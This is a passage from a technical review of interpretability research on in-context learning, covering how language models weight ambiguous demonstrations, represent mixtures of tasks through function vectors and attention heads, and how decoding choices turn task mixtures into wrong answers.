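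The fitted weights show the shift towards clear demonstrations as well. These are the results for five demonstrations, with the last two columns calculated from the published weights:

| Task | Entropy, isolated | Entropy, with context | Weight on clear demonstrations, isolated | Weight on clear demonstrations, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.980 | 0.893 | 46% | 77% |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.974 | 0.877 | 56% | 73% |
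| Japanese | 0.992 | 0.967 | 46% | 69% |
| French | 0.966 | 0.889 | 57% | 69% |
| Capitalising | 0.992 | 0.901 | 53% | 92% |

If all five demonstrations had equal weight, the two clear ones would have 40% of the total. With context, the demonstrations in the same two positions had 39 to 51% of the weight on the five tasks without ambiguity, so position explains only a small part of the increase. One of those comparison figures may be wrong, because the published table lists the same five weights for two tasks.

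### Ambiguity or repetition

In four of the five tasks, every ambiguous demonstration has an output identical to its input. The heads might therefore attend less to these demonstrations because they repeat a word, not because they are ambiguous. This would also explain how the model can tell ambiguous demonstrations from unambiguous ones when it processes each in isolation, since the repetition in "let: let" is visible even if nothing else in the prompt indicates the task.

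The Japanese task is the exception, because "university: 大学" is ambiguous without repeating anything. Context lowered the entropy by only 0.025 on this task, compared with 0.077 to 0.097 on the others, and by only 0.016 with ten demonstrations. The fitted weights still moved clearly towards the unambiguous demonstrations, so repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence that these heads favour informative demonstrations is weaker than the averages suggest. A good test would use a target task in which the unambiguous demonstrations are the repetitions.

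### Where attention goes and what it carries

Context between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend, which depends on the queries and keys, or by changing the information in the values. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by running the model with and without context and combining the stored activations in all four possible ways. They extracted function vectors from each combination, injected them, and measured the resulting accuracy.

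Let $F(r, c)$ be this accuracy, where $r$ is 1 if the query vectors and keys come from the run with context and 0 if they come from the isolated run, and $c$ does the same for the values. The contribution of attention routing is its average effect with the old and the new values:

$$\phi_{\text{routing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\right]$$

The same formula, with the two roles swapped, gives the contribution of the values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy is 30% without context, 50% with new routing only, 34% with new values only and 56% with both. New routing adds 20 points with the old values and 22 with the new ones, so its contribution is the average, 21 points. New values add 4 points with the old routing and 6 with the new, so their contribution is 5 points. The two contributions add up to the full gain of 26 points.

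Wang and colleagues counted a contribution as active if it reached 5 percentage points. They had 30 combinations of ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement for each model:

| Model | Routing only | Values only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
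| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All models | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 |

Better routing was active in 146 of the 180 ambiguous cases, compared with 56 for the values. On tasks without ambiguous demonstrations, neither was active in 48 of 90 cases, so context between demonstrations helps most when there is a competing task to rule out. In the averages for each task, routing usually contributed more than the values, and its contribution was more consistently positive. Changing the values sometimes made the function vector worse.

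Bakalova and colleagues had reached a compatible result by patching. In prompts with ambiguous demonstrations, they replaced what those demonstrations pass to the last token with activations from prompts whose demonstrations were all ambiguous or all clear. Neither replacement lowered accuracy significantly, which suggests that the ambiguous demonstrations had little influence on the final task signal. The clear demonstrations carried the task information, and the presence of ambiguous ones changed the clear ones' representations in a way that helped override the misleading signal.

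Wang and colleagues also tested what directs the last token's attention to the clear demonstrations. When they replaced the token's query vector with one from a prompt with demonstrations of an unrelated task, the accuracy of the resulting function vector fell from 0.52 to 0.19 in one ambiguous task. When they instead took the query vector from a prompt with the right demonstrations but a different query word, accuracy fell only to 0.39. So the demonstrations mostly determine how attention is divided. The main exception was the capitalisation task, where the query word mattered more.

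The demonstrations don't have to show the right task. In an exploratory test, the researchers took query vectors from prompts that repeated each input or reversed the pairs. On most tasks, the function vectors worked about as well as with the original demonstrations. If the model first inferred the task and then searched for demonstrations that fit it, query vectors from a prompt full of copies should direct attention to copied pairs such as "let: let". The query vector seems to carry a more general cue than the identity of the task.

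### Why dilution can still happen

Wang and colleagues also proved that the best solution for a simplified one-layer transformer with two possible tasks gives the tasks opposite vectors, $u$ and $-u$, and gives ambiguous demonstrations no attention whenever the prompt contains a clear one. Any weight on an ambiguous demonstration would pull the sum away from the target task's vector. Real models still give ambiguous demonstrations some attention. In Gemma 2 2B, the seven ambiguous demonstrations in the ten-demonstration past-tense prompts got about a third of the attention.

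In the simplified model, an ambiguous demonstration can also dilute the target signal without adding a competing one. If its vector is zero, halfway between $u$ and $-u$, and it has 30% of the weight, the sum is $0.7u$ rather than $u$. Wang and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish this case from competition, because they measured how well function vectors elicit the target task, but not how strongly those vectors encode the competing task.

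In a summary for general readers, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* suggests that unclear or misleading examples may have less influence than expected. This may hold for ambiguous demonstrations, but the experiments don't cover conflicting ones. The line 7 ? 2 = 5 clearly shows a rule, but it is the wrong rule. Favouring clear demonstrations would not make a head ignore this line, so this kind of reweighting might offer little protection against the errors that Jiao and colleagues found.

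Reweighting is also consistent with the weaker target signal that Yang and colleagues found in prompts with "Hwasong-6: North Korea". They compared ambiguous prompts with clear ones, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the same ambiguous prompts with and without context between demonstrations. Reweighting can correct much of the dilution from an ambiguous demonstration and still leave the target signal weaker than it would be without that demonstration. In the numerical example, moving attention raises the signal from 8.2 to 9.6, but a prompt with only clear demonstrations would reach 10.

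The two studies also examined mostly different attention heads, so an ambiguous demonstration could weaken the signal in lexical task heads while shifts in attention preserve the function vector. Most of the detailed results on reweighting come from a small base model, Gemma 2 2B, while most of Yang and colleagues' results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The difference in models probably matters less, because better routing also occurred in 24 of the 30 ambiguous cases in the Llama model.

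The prompts may matter more. The missile demonstration doesn't repeat its input, so it resembles the Japanese task, where context concentrated attention the least. Yang and colleagues' ambiguous number lists contain no clear demonstration, so the heads have nothing better to attend to. Applying Wang and colleagues' method to the product prompts would show how much reweighting helps there. One could extract the vector for the missile demonstration alone and inject it into the bare prompt "Bluesmobile:" to see whether the model answers "Dodge" or "America". One could then measure that vector's weight in the full prompt.

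## Prompts that mix two tasks on purpose

In the prompts discussed so far, the second task comes from a flaw, such as an ambiguous missile or one wrong sum. Researchers have also written prompts that openly demonstrate several tasks, with an equal number of examples of each, which tests more directly whether a model can represent two tasks at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that the model's output probabilities then spread over the answers to several of the tasks, an effect they call task superposition.

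### Four mixtures of tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four mixtures:

| Input | Tasks in the mixture |
|---|---|
| A sum, such as 91 + 83 | give the result in digits, in English, in French or in Spanish |
| The name of a country | name its capital, name its continent, or write the country in capital letters |
| Two numbers | copy the first, copy the second, or add them |
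| A word | give the first or the last letter, in lower or upper case |

Each mixture had 100 prompts, with 20 demonstrations of every task in random order. In one printed example, Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11 to the four correct versions of the answer to 91 + 83, which left less than 0.02 for everything else. Since each task had the same number of demonstrations, a model that matched the mixture's proportions exactly would have given each answer 0.25.

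In all four mixtures, every model gave at least two tasks a median probability well above zero, but no model's probabilities closely matched the equal shares of the tasks in the prompt. For the sums, Llama gave the most probability to digits and Qwen to English words. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to capitals than to the other two country tasks. Every model gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word, even though half of the demonstrations used that task. A model's defaults evidently still matter when a prompt demonstrates each task 20 times.

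Some of these results are hard to interpret because Xiong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and the model computes each of these after seeing the tokens before it. If "one hundred and seventy-four" starts with the token "one", that token fits any sum from 100 to 199. The model could therefore divide its probability between languages first and work out the rest of the sum later. The task with two numbers is better evidence that a model prepares several different answers at once, because copying and adding usually require different numbers from the start.

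A user wouldn't see this superposition in the text. Xiong and colleagues report that once the model produces the first token, it tends to continue with just one task. They call this generation collapse.

### How closely the output follows the mixture

Xiong and colleagues tested whether superposition requires training on mixed prompts by training a small GPT-2 model, with about 86 million parameters, from scratch. Its inputs were strings of eight characters, and its eight tasks were to return the first character, the second, and so on. Every training prompt demonstrated only one task.

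They then mixed demonstrations for the second and sixth characters in varying proportions. The output probabilities roughly followed the proportions, with about 0.5 for each character when the prompt contained equal numbers of both. A second model, trained to add a fixed number to its input, behaved similarly when the prompt mixed "add 2" with "add 6". So a model can divide its output probability between tasks even if they never appeared together in training.

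In a test with six arithmetic tasks, Xiong and colleagues compared Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models usually had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and their probabilities matched the mixture of tasks in the prompt more closely. If this also holds for newer models, making a model larger won't by itself make it ignore a minority task in its prompt.

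Xiong and colleagues describe superposition with a formula, which they call an oversimplification:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the weight the model gives to a task, and the factor before it is the probability of an output if the model did only that task. The formula multiplies the two for each task and adds the results.

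### States between two task vectors

If the model mixes tasks internally, its state on a mixed prompt should lie between its states on prompts for the single tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested this in Llama-3 8B by extracting function vectors with Hendel and colleagues' method. For a prompt with two tasks, the vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the single tasks, and its position depended on the proportion of each task in the prompt. One would expect such intermediate vectors if a prompt's function vector is roughly a weighted sum over its demonstrations. However, the researchers plotted the vectors on two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so the plots can't show differences in other directions.

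They also made intermediate vectors themselves by taking a weighted average:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, v_2$$

The vector $v_\lambda$ is a weighted average of the vectors for two tasks, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with weight $\lambda$ on the first. When Xiong and colleagues patched $v_\lambda$ into queries without demonstrations, the model assigned probability to the answers for both tasks. Compared with mixed prompts, though, irrelevant outputs got more probability, and the balance between the tasks changed less evenly with $\lambda$. When the tasks were translation into German and Italian, irrelevant outputs together took a large share of the probability, although the two translations were still usually the two most likely answers. The researchers conclude that a weighted average can produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

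In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) confirmed the basic picture in small models, for which they could calculate the correct mixture exactly. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of one of three loaded dice, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was. The other experiments used Markov chains (sequences of symbols) with different transition probabilities, and linear regression with noise. The transformers had 6 layers for the dice and the Markov chains and 16 for the regression.

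For each die, Yan and colleagues averaged the model's states late in the sequence and subtracted the average over all three dice. The three resulting task vectors form the corners of a triangle. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Such a shape, with any number of corners, is called a simplex. After allowing for the position in the sequence and the latest token, they could describe most states well as points in this triangle, except in the last layers of some models.

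Each state's weights closely matched the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the three dice. Early in a sequence, the state was near the middle of the triangle, and it moved towards one die's corner as the rolls made that die more likely.

With these probabilities, the best prediction for the next roll is

$$P(x_{t+1} = a \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_k P(a \mid k)\; P(k \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

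where $k$ stands for a die and $a$ for a possible roll. Suppose there are only two dice, both equally likely at first. Die A shows a six half the time and die B shows one 10% of the time. After a single six, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of A, so A has a probability of 83%. The mixture formula gives the next six a probability of

$$0.83 \times 0.5 + 0.17 \times 0.1 \approx 0.43$$

A model that chose the more likely die and ignored the other would predict 0.50. After three sixes in a row, the mixture formula also gives almost 0.50, so only cases where the die is uncertain can show which method a model uses.

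Yan and colleagues created such uncertain cases by steering. They replaced the part of the state that lies in the plane of the triangle with a randomly chosen mixture and checked whether the output changed to match it. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Steering reduced the mismatch from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. When they assigned the mixture's weights to the wrong corners or rotated the triangle in its plane, the mismatch was 0.14 to 0.20.

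This is causal evidence that the weights affect the output. However, the unsteered model is an easy baseline to beat, because nothing in its sequence corresponds to the randomly chosen mixture. The output of the single most likely task would be a stricter baseline. For dice A and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of a six is 0.34 under the mixture formula and 0.50 under die A alone.

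The weights are less helpful for telling the two senses of dilution apart. Because Yan and colleagues subtract the overall average, the three task vectors add up to zero. Adding 0.3 times a competing task's vector to a state therefore has the same effect as raising that task's weight by 0.2 and lowering the other two by 0.1 each. So the target task's weight can fall even if its signal hasn't shrunk in absolute size.

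Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On word tasks such as antonyms, the models' states moved towards the right task vector with more demonstrations. The researchers didn't steer these models, and they call this evidence observational. For pretrained models, the patching by Xiong and colleagues is therefore still the more direct test, even though it produced irrelevant outputs.

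Their results also limit how far the triangle can explain a model's behaviour. When they trained small models on many additional tasks, the states for unfamiliar tasks were almost perpendicular to the plane of the triangle. Removing this plane eliminated the benefit of context for the three main dice or Markov chains, but only 12 to 13% of it for unfamiliar ones. A search for a competing task among the vectors of known tasks could therefore miss a task that the model has only just learned from the prompt.

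### How quickly the evidence adds up

The mixture formula doesn't specify how much each demonstration should change the weights. Bigelow and colleagues developed an equation for personas that adds up the effects of examples and steering, and they also tested it on two conflicting ways to label sentences. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct example sentences about finance, labelled with the meanings of "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" swapped, so the meanings the model knew from training competed with the new ones in the prompt. The model needed many more examples to adopt the new meanings than to adopt a persona, but the equation still predicted its behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.96.

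Setting the log-odds in their equation to zero gives the number of examples at which the new behaviour becomes more likely than the old one:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

As before, $b$ is the model's initial inclination, $a\,m$ is the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly examples add up. With invented values of $b = -3$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the crossover point $N^*$ is 9. The probability of the new behaviour is 46% after eight examples and 54% after ten, so a rise of only 8 points changes the most likely answer. In the persona experiments, the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones.

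The equation describes averages over many prompts better than raw results. An average of 50% could reflect superposition, with the model giving the two behaviours about equal probability on every prompt. The same average could also arise without superposition, if the model strongly favours the new behaviour on half the prompts and the old one on the rest.

All the examples in these experiments supported the same behaviour. But Bigelow and colleagues derive their equation from a more general expression, in which the evidence depends on how many more examples fit one behaviour than the other. That makes it possible to compare three assumptions about a mixed prompt. Suppose that 12 demonstrations show one task and 8 show another, and that neither task has an initial advantage:

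| Assumption | Probability of the majority task |
|---|---|
| One task for the whole prompt, with 5% slips | 99.999% |
| One task, with evidence discounted as above ($\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$) | 71% |
| A separate choice of task on every line | 59% |

The first row uses the same slip rate as the earlier calculation with two rules. The last row comes from a standard formula for estimating an unknown proportion, $(12 + 1)/(20 + 2)$.

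The small GPT-2 models' output roughly followed the proportions in the prompt, which most resembles the last row. This is surprising because each of their training prompts contained only one task. The result also means the task weights in Xiong and colleagues' formula needn't be the probabilities that one task applies to the whole prompt. A person would probably take a wrong demonstration for a mistake, but a model may respond as if the task sometimes changes.

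### Demonstrations that remove unwanted tasks

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, propose that demonstrations help in a different way, by removing information that the intended task doesn't need. They argue that a query without demonstrations already contains information for many tasks. After "Donald Trump, label:", for example, a model might answer "President" when the user wants "Male".

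To test this, they placed a filter on the last token's state in Llama 3.2-1B and trained only the filter, using film reviews and their correct sentiment labels. The state consists of 2,048 numbers, but the filter could pass information along only a few directions. Even when the filter was limited to at most two directions, accuracy without demonstrations improved considerably.

The second half of this filter can also shift the information that remains towards particular answer words. When Cho and colleagues changed the labels to "A" and "B", retraining only the second half gave 84% accuracy, while retraining only the first half gave 0%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from promoting the right words rather than removing the wrong ones.

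In ordinary runs with demonstrations, they identified attention heads that seemed to do similar filtering. Ablating one of these denoising heads, as they call them, reduced the share of the variation in the model's states that passed through the trained filter. Cho and colleagues then ablated all the denoising heads they had found and compared the loss with the effect of removing random heads. For Llama 3.2-1B with eight demonstrations, they report these average accuracies over six datasets:

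| Demonstrations | All heads intact | Denoising heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 71.0% | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| None with the correct label | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |

The second row is more informative because the model can't copy the right label from the prompt. The heads clearly matter there, though accuracy was low even before they were removed. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, removing the heads made little difference when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but it lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 37.5% when no demonstration had the correct label.

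These results don't show that a particular unwanted task disappears. One could train a probe to read a person's profession from the model's state and check whether the probe becomes less accurate when the demonstrations ask for gender. If its accuracy didn't fall, the demonstrations might be making gender more prominent without removing the profession.

Cho and colleagues also found that their account fails for tasks in which each input has its own output, such as naming capitals. No filter improved on the model's ordinary state for that task, but one did help with naming people's professions, where many inputs share an answer. Naming a product's maker is more like naming professions, since the answer for both Siri and the iPhone is "Apple". For the Bluesmobile, the account would suggest that "Hwasong-6: North Korea" leaves country information in the model's state, and that a clearer demonstration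 would have removed this information. The producer task would then be relatively weaker even if its own signal stayed the same.

Instructions improved accuracy without producing the same filtering, so removing unwanted information can't fully explain how models settle on a task.

### When a mixture becomes a wrong answer

Two active tasks don't necessarily cause an error. Suppose a model gives the target task a weight of 60% and the competing task 40%, and each task leads with certainty to a different answer. The target's answer then has a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, will be right every time. If both tasks lead to the same answer, as with "Berlin" for the German capital and the largest German city, the mixture can't cause an error.

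The weights alone don't decide the outcome, because the model may be surer of one answer than of the other. Let $w$ be the weight of the target task, $p_T$ the probability of the right answer if the model does the target task, and $p_C$ the probability of the competing answer if it does the competing task. If the two tasks don't support each other's answers, the right answer is more likely than the competing one when

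$$w\,p_T > (1 - w)\,p_C$$

Suppose the model is 60% sure that Dodge made the Bluesmobile and 95% sure that the car is American. If the producer task has a weight of 60% and the country task has a weight of 40%, "Dodge" gets 0.36 and "America" gets 0.38. The model answers "America" even though the producer task has the larger weight. Raising that weight to 62% reverses the result, with 0.372 for "Dodge" and 0.361 for "America". So the same competing signal could cause errors for obscure products but not for familiar ones, and an error doesn't prove that the competing task had the larger weight.

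Models often don't use greedy decoding. They can instead sample the next token, so that a token with a probability of 0.4 comes up 40% of the time. A setting called temperature $T$ adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the likelier tokens. This table shows how often the answer is right if both tasks lead to certain, one-token answers:

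| Weight of the target task | Greedy decoding | Sampling, $T = 0.5$ | Sampling, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 100% | 54% | 52% |
| 48% | 0% | 46% | 48% |

If the probability of the right answer falls from 52% to 48%, every greedy answer changes from right to wrong, but accuracy with ordinary sampling drops by only 4 points. A fall from 100% to 60% leaves greedy answers unchanged but makes sampled answers wrong 40% of the time. Experiments that report only accuracy can therefore miss a large dilution or make a small one look large.

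With sampling, a task that appears in only a minority of the demonstrations can still cause errors. If a model chose each task as often as it appeared in Jiao and colleagues' prompts, one subtraction among four demonstrations would lead it to subtract 25% of the time, and one among eight would lead it to subtract 12.5% of the time. Greedy decoding would give the right answer in both cases. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which complicates the comparison, but repeating the experiment with both decoding methods would show how many of the errors come from sampling.

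In generation collapse, one sampled token from the competing task may commit the model to that task for the rest of its answer. Sampling several complete answers and taking the most common one can help. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and there is only one competing answer, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time. This may partly explain why voting helped DeepSeek-V3 in *Patterns Over Principles*, although voting would also correct random slips in the reasoning. Voting makes the result worse if the competing answer is more likely than the right one. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the same vote is right only about 25% of the time.

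## Tasks that can be triggered but not read as words

Yang and colleagues measured dilution only in lexical task heads, so they would have missed any task signal that doesn't translate into words. If the missile in the Bluesmobile prompt weakened "company" in those heads but left a second, wordless signal for the producer task intact, the model's total signal for that task would have weakened much less than the measurements suggest. Conversely, "country" could appear among a head's top words without influencing the answer.

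### Function vectors that don't translate into words

Function vectors are the obvious candidates for a signal that triggers a task but can't be read as words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested them in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The 12 tasks included naming antonyms, capitals, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. For each task, Nadaf averaged the model's state at the last token over 15 prompts with demonstrations and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Nadaf then multiplied the difference by a factor, usually between 0.5 and 5, and added it to the model's state on new queries.

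For comparison, Nadaf applied the logit lens to queries without the vector and counted how often the first token of the right answer was among the top ten. The vector and the lens each counted as successful on a task if they exceeded 10% accuracy at their best layer. These are the results for all 72 combinations of task and model:

| | Vector succeeds | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
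| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The lens failed in 10 of the 68 cases in which the vector worked. One of these was naming capitals in the base version of Llama. Adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the lens found the capital at most 5.6% of the time.

The scoring may explain part of that gap. The 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. This is surprisingly low, because a model that knows its capitals would be expected to rank "Tokyo" among the ten likeliest continuations of "The capital of Japan is" more often. Nadaf accepted the steered answer anywhere in the first five tokens but scored the lens only on the next token. The continuation "the city of Tokyo" would therefore count as a success for the vector and a failure for the lens. On the first-letter task, which had the largest gap (96% against 4.7%), even an output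 that repeated the whole word could count as a success for the vector, because it would contain the right letter.

These results also concern words for the answer, not the words for the task that a lexical task head produces. Nadaf also applied the lens to the function vectors themselves, which is more relevant here. The lens translated even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy into fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, only 0.3 to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens matched any correct answer, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues checked the tokens from single heads against a list of task words such as "opposite" or "past", but Nadaf didn't do this for the vectors.

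One type of vector was partly readable. For the first-letter task in the base version of Llama, about 82% of the top tokens were single characters, though not the correct letters. Lexical heads that give "cities" for a question about capitals similarly indicate the kind of answer required. Checking Nadaf's vectors against Yang and colleagues' word lists would show how often vectors are partly readable in this way. If most of the vectors contain no task words, a task's lexical heads could be only weakly active while its function vector is strong.

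Nadaf also tried more powerful ways of reading the model's states. A tuned lens, which corrects each layer's activations before translating them into words, closed only one of 14 gaps. (The paper counts 14 gaps in this check but 10 in its main results.) A small neural network probe, which can detect patterns that a linear probe can't, recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases.

Nadaf tested whether such a probe had only learned which answers are common by training an identical one on shuffled labels. On the colour task, the real probe had the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time, but the control did 88 to 99% of the time, because a list of ten likely colours covers most objects. A probe for a competing task needs the same kind of control, especially when there are only a few tasks to choose from.

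A method based on the logit lens could also easily miss a task signal that an ambiguous demonstration weakened or strengthened in the early layers. In the examples that Nadaf plots, the vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, but the lens became useful only around layers 28 to 32. Most of the lexical task heads in Yang and colleagues' printed examples are in layer 13 or later.

### Different heads for the same task

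Yang and colleagues compared lexical task heads with the heads that produce function vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected the 20 of 1,024 attention heads that contributed most to function vectors across all tasks. They report that these were mostly different from the lexical task heads, but they show this in a chart and don't give the number of shared heads.

The comparison may understate the overlap because Yang and colleagues selected lexical heads separately for each task but used one set of function-vector heads for all tasks. A head that helps trigger only "name the producer" could be important for the Bluesmobile, yet its average across all tasks could be too low to put it in the top 20. Selecting function-vector heads for each task, as Pham and colleagues did in some of their experiments, would make the comparison fairer.

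Even function vectors for the same task can come from different attention heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extends Todd and colleagues' method from demonstrations to instructions. It replaces the shuffled demonstrations with text that gives no information about the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks.

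In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared only seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share about 0.4 on average, so the overlap is well above chance. It is much lower than the 73% that Yang and colleagues found for lexical heads, although the two figures come from different selection methods.

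The two kinds of vector seem to complement each other. In most of the models, adding both gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. Some of this gain may come from the size of the intervention, because adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. Davidson and colleagues add that their methods can't rule out a common representation that function vectors fail to capture.

An ambiguous demonstration could therefore dilute one signal for the target task and leave another intact. One could test this by adding the instruction "Name the company that makes each product" to the Bluesmobile prompt and measuring lexical heads and both kinds of function-vector heads. If the missile demonstration still weakened the lexical heads but the model now answered "Dodge", the signal from the instruction might be making up for the loss. A weak lexical signal would then predict errors poorly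 in prompts that combine instructions with demonstrations.

### Heads that represent a task in every format

Lexical task heads respond to the same task across different prompting styles. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examined whether heads with this consistency are also the ones that make a model do the task. The study used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Its seven tasks included antonyms, synonyms and plurals, and each appeared in three formats: English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions.

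To find consistent heads, they gave the model 1,050 prompts and measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scores high if its outputs are similar for two prompts with the same task, whatever their format, and different for two prompts with different tasks. In symbols, the score is

$$r_{\ell j} = \rho(M_{\ell j}, D)$$

where $M_{\ell j}$ contains the cosine similarities between the outputs of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $D$ contains a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same task and a 0 for each other pair, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. They found the causally important heads by patching, much as Todd and colleagues had done.

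The two methods identified almost entirely different heads. Their top fives had no heads in common in any model, and their top 20s shared one, zero, four and one in the four models. To check whether patching within a single format explained the difference, Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into another. The same causal heads ranked highest again, rather than the consistent ones.

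The function vectors depended heavily on format. For the same task, vectors from word pairs and from multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Comparisons of task signals therefore have to keep the format fixed, or a change of format could be mistaken for a loss of the task. Yang and colleagues' ambiguous and control prompts for products share the same format.

Opiełka and colleagues also tested what each kind of vector does when two tasks compete. One prompt contained three pairs of antonyms, then two translations from English to French, and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and only 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for the antonym task, summed either from the causal heads or from the consistent ones. This table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

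| Format the vector came from | Vector from causal heads | Vector from consistent heads |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts evidently carried over the language as well as the task, and the one from multiple-choice prompts carried over the answer format. The vector from the consistent heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

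These figures come from the layer where each vector from English word pairs had its strongest effect. Across tasks and models, vectors from the consistent heads generally had smaller effects when the formats matched. They also had very little effect in prompts without demonstrations. So a signal may be unable to start a task by itself but still determine which of two tasks the model performs when the prompt has already activated both.

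This complicates the test for whether a readable competing task matters. Even if patching the "country" heads into the bare prompt "Bluesmobile:" had no effect, the same heads might still matter in a prompt where the producer and country tasks are both active, so the test has to use the ambiguous prompt.

It is unclear whether lexical task heads belong with the consistent heads, because neither study compared the two sets. Both kinds of head respond to a task across different kinds of prompt, but lexical heads can trigger some tasks in bare prompts, which the vectors from consistent heads could barely do.

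### Signals spread over several positions

Patching activations at a poorly chosen position in the prompt can make an important signal look irrelevant. *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a paper on the 2026 programme of the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that a probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified the task with 100% accuracy at positions where patching had no effect. Replacing the activation at a single position never made the model switch tasks, whichever of its 28 layers was patched.

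Replacing the activations at the output tokens of all the demonstrations at once was far more effective, transferring the task in up to 96% of 50 trials at layer 8 (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). In experiments on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, such interventions worked best at about 30% of a model's depth.

The 0% result can't apply to every single-position intervention, because Hendel and colleagues transferred tasks by replacing only the state at the last token. This often worked even when the prompt demonstrated a different task. Failure is easier to understand when an experimenter changes the task signal at only one demonstration. In a prompt with five demonstrations, the other four still support the original task.

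The paper also found that disrupting the query position impaired the task in 53 to 100% of cases, while disrupting any one demonstration had no effect. This is consistent with Jiao and colleagues' finding that one corrupted demonstration lowers accuracy, because a corrupted demonstration adds evidence for another rule, while disruption only removes evidence, which the remaining demonstrations can make up for. Even if removing the missile's signal at one position didn't change the model's answer, the missile could still have affected it through other tokens.

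The timing of a measurement also matters, because the task representations that Li and colleagues could transfer between prompts formed mainly just before an answer. In some of their prompts, the model had to apply a different task to each of several words in a row. The state before the first answer carried only the first task, and the representations of later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. Patching the commas alone didn't fully restore the later tasks, so part of their representation probably lay elsewhere.

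Yang and colleagues measured attention heads at the last token of the prompt, which suits one-word answers. In Jiao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the models wrote out their reasoning, so a competing task might become active only partway through the response, and a measurement at the end of the prompt would miss it.

Li and colleagues also show that "inert" is a matter of degree. When they patched an activation from the colon after "Q" into the same position of another prompt, it had little effect. When they moved it to the colon just before the answer, it partly restored the task. The activation contained usable information about the task, but the model apparently didn't use it from its original position.

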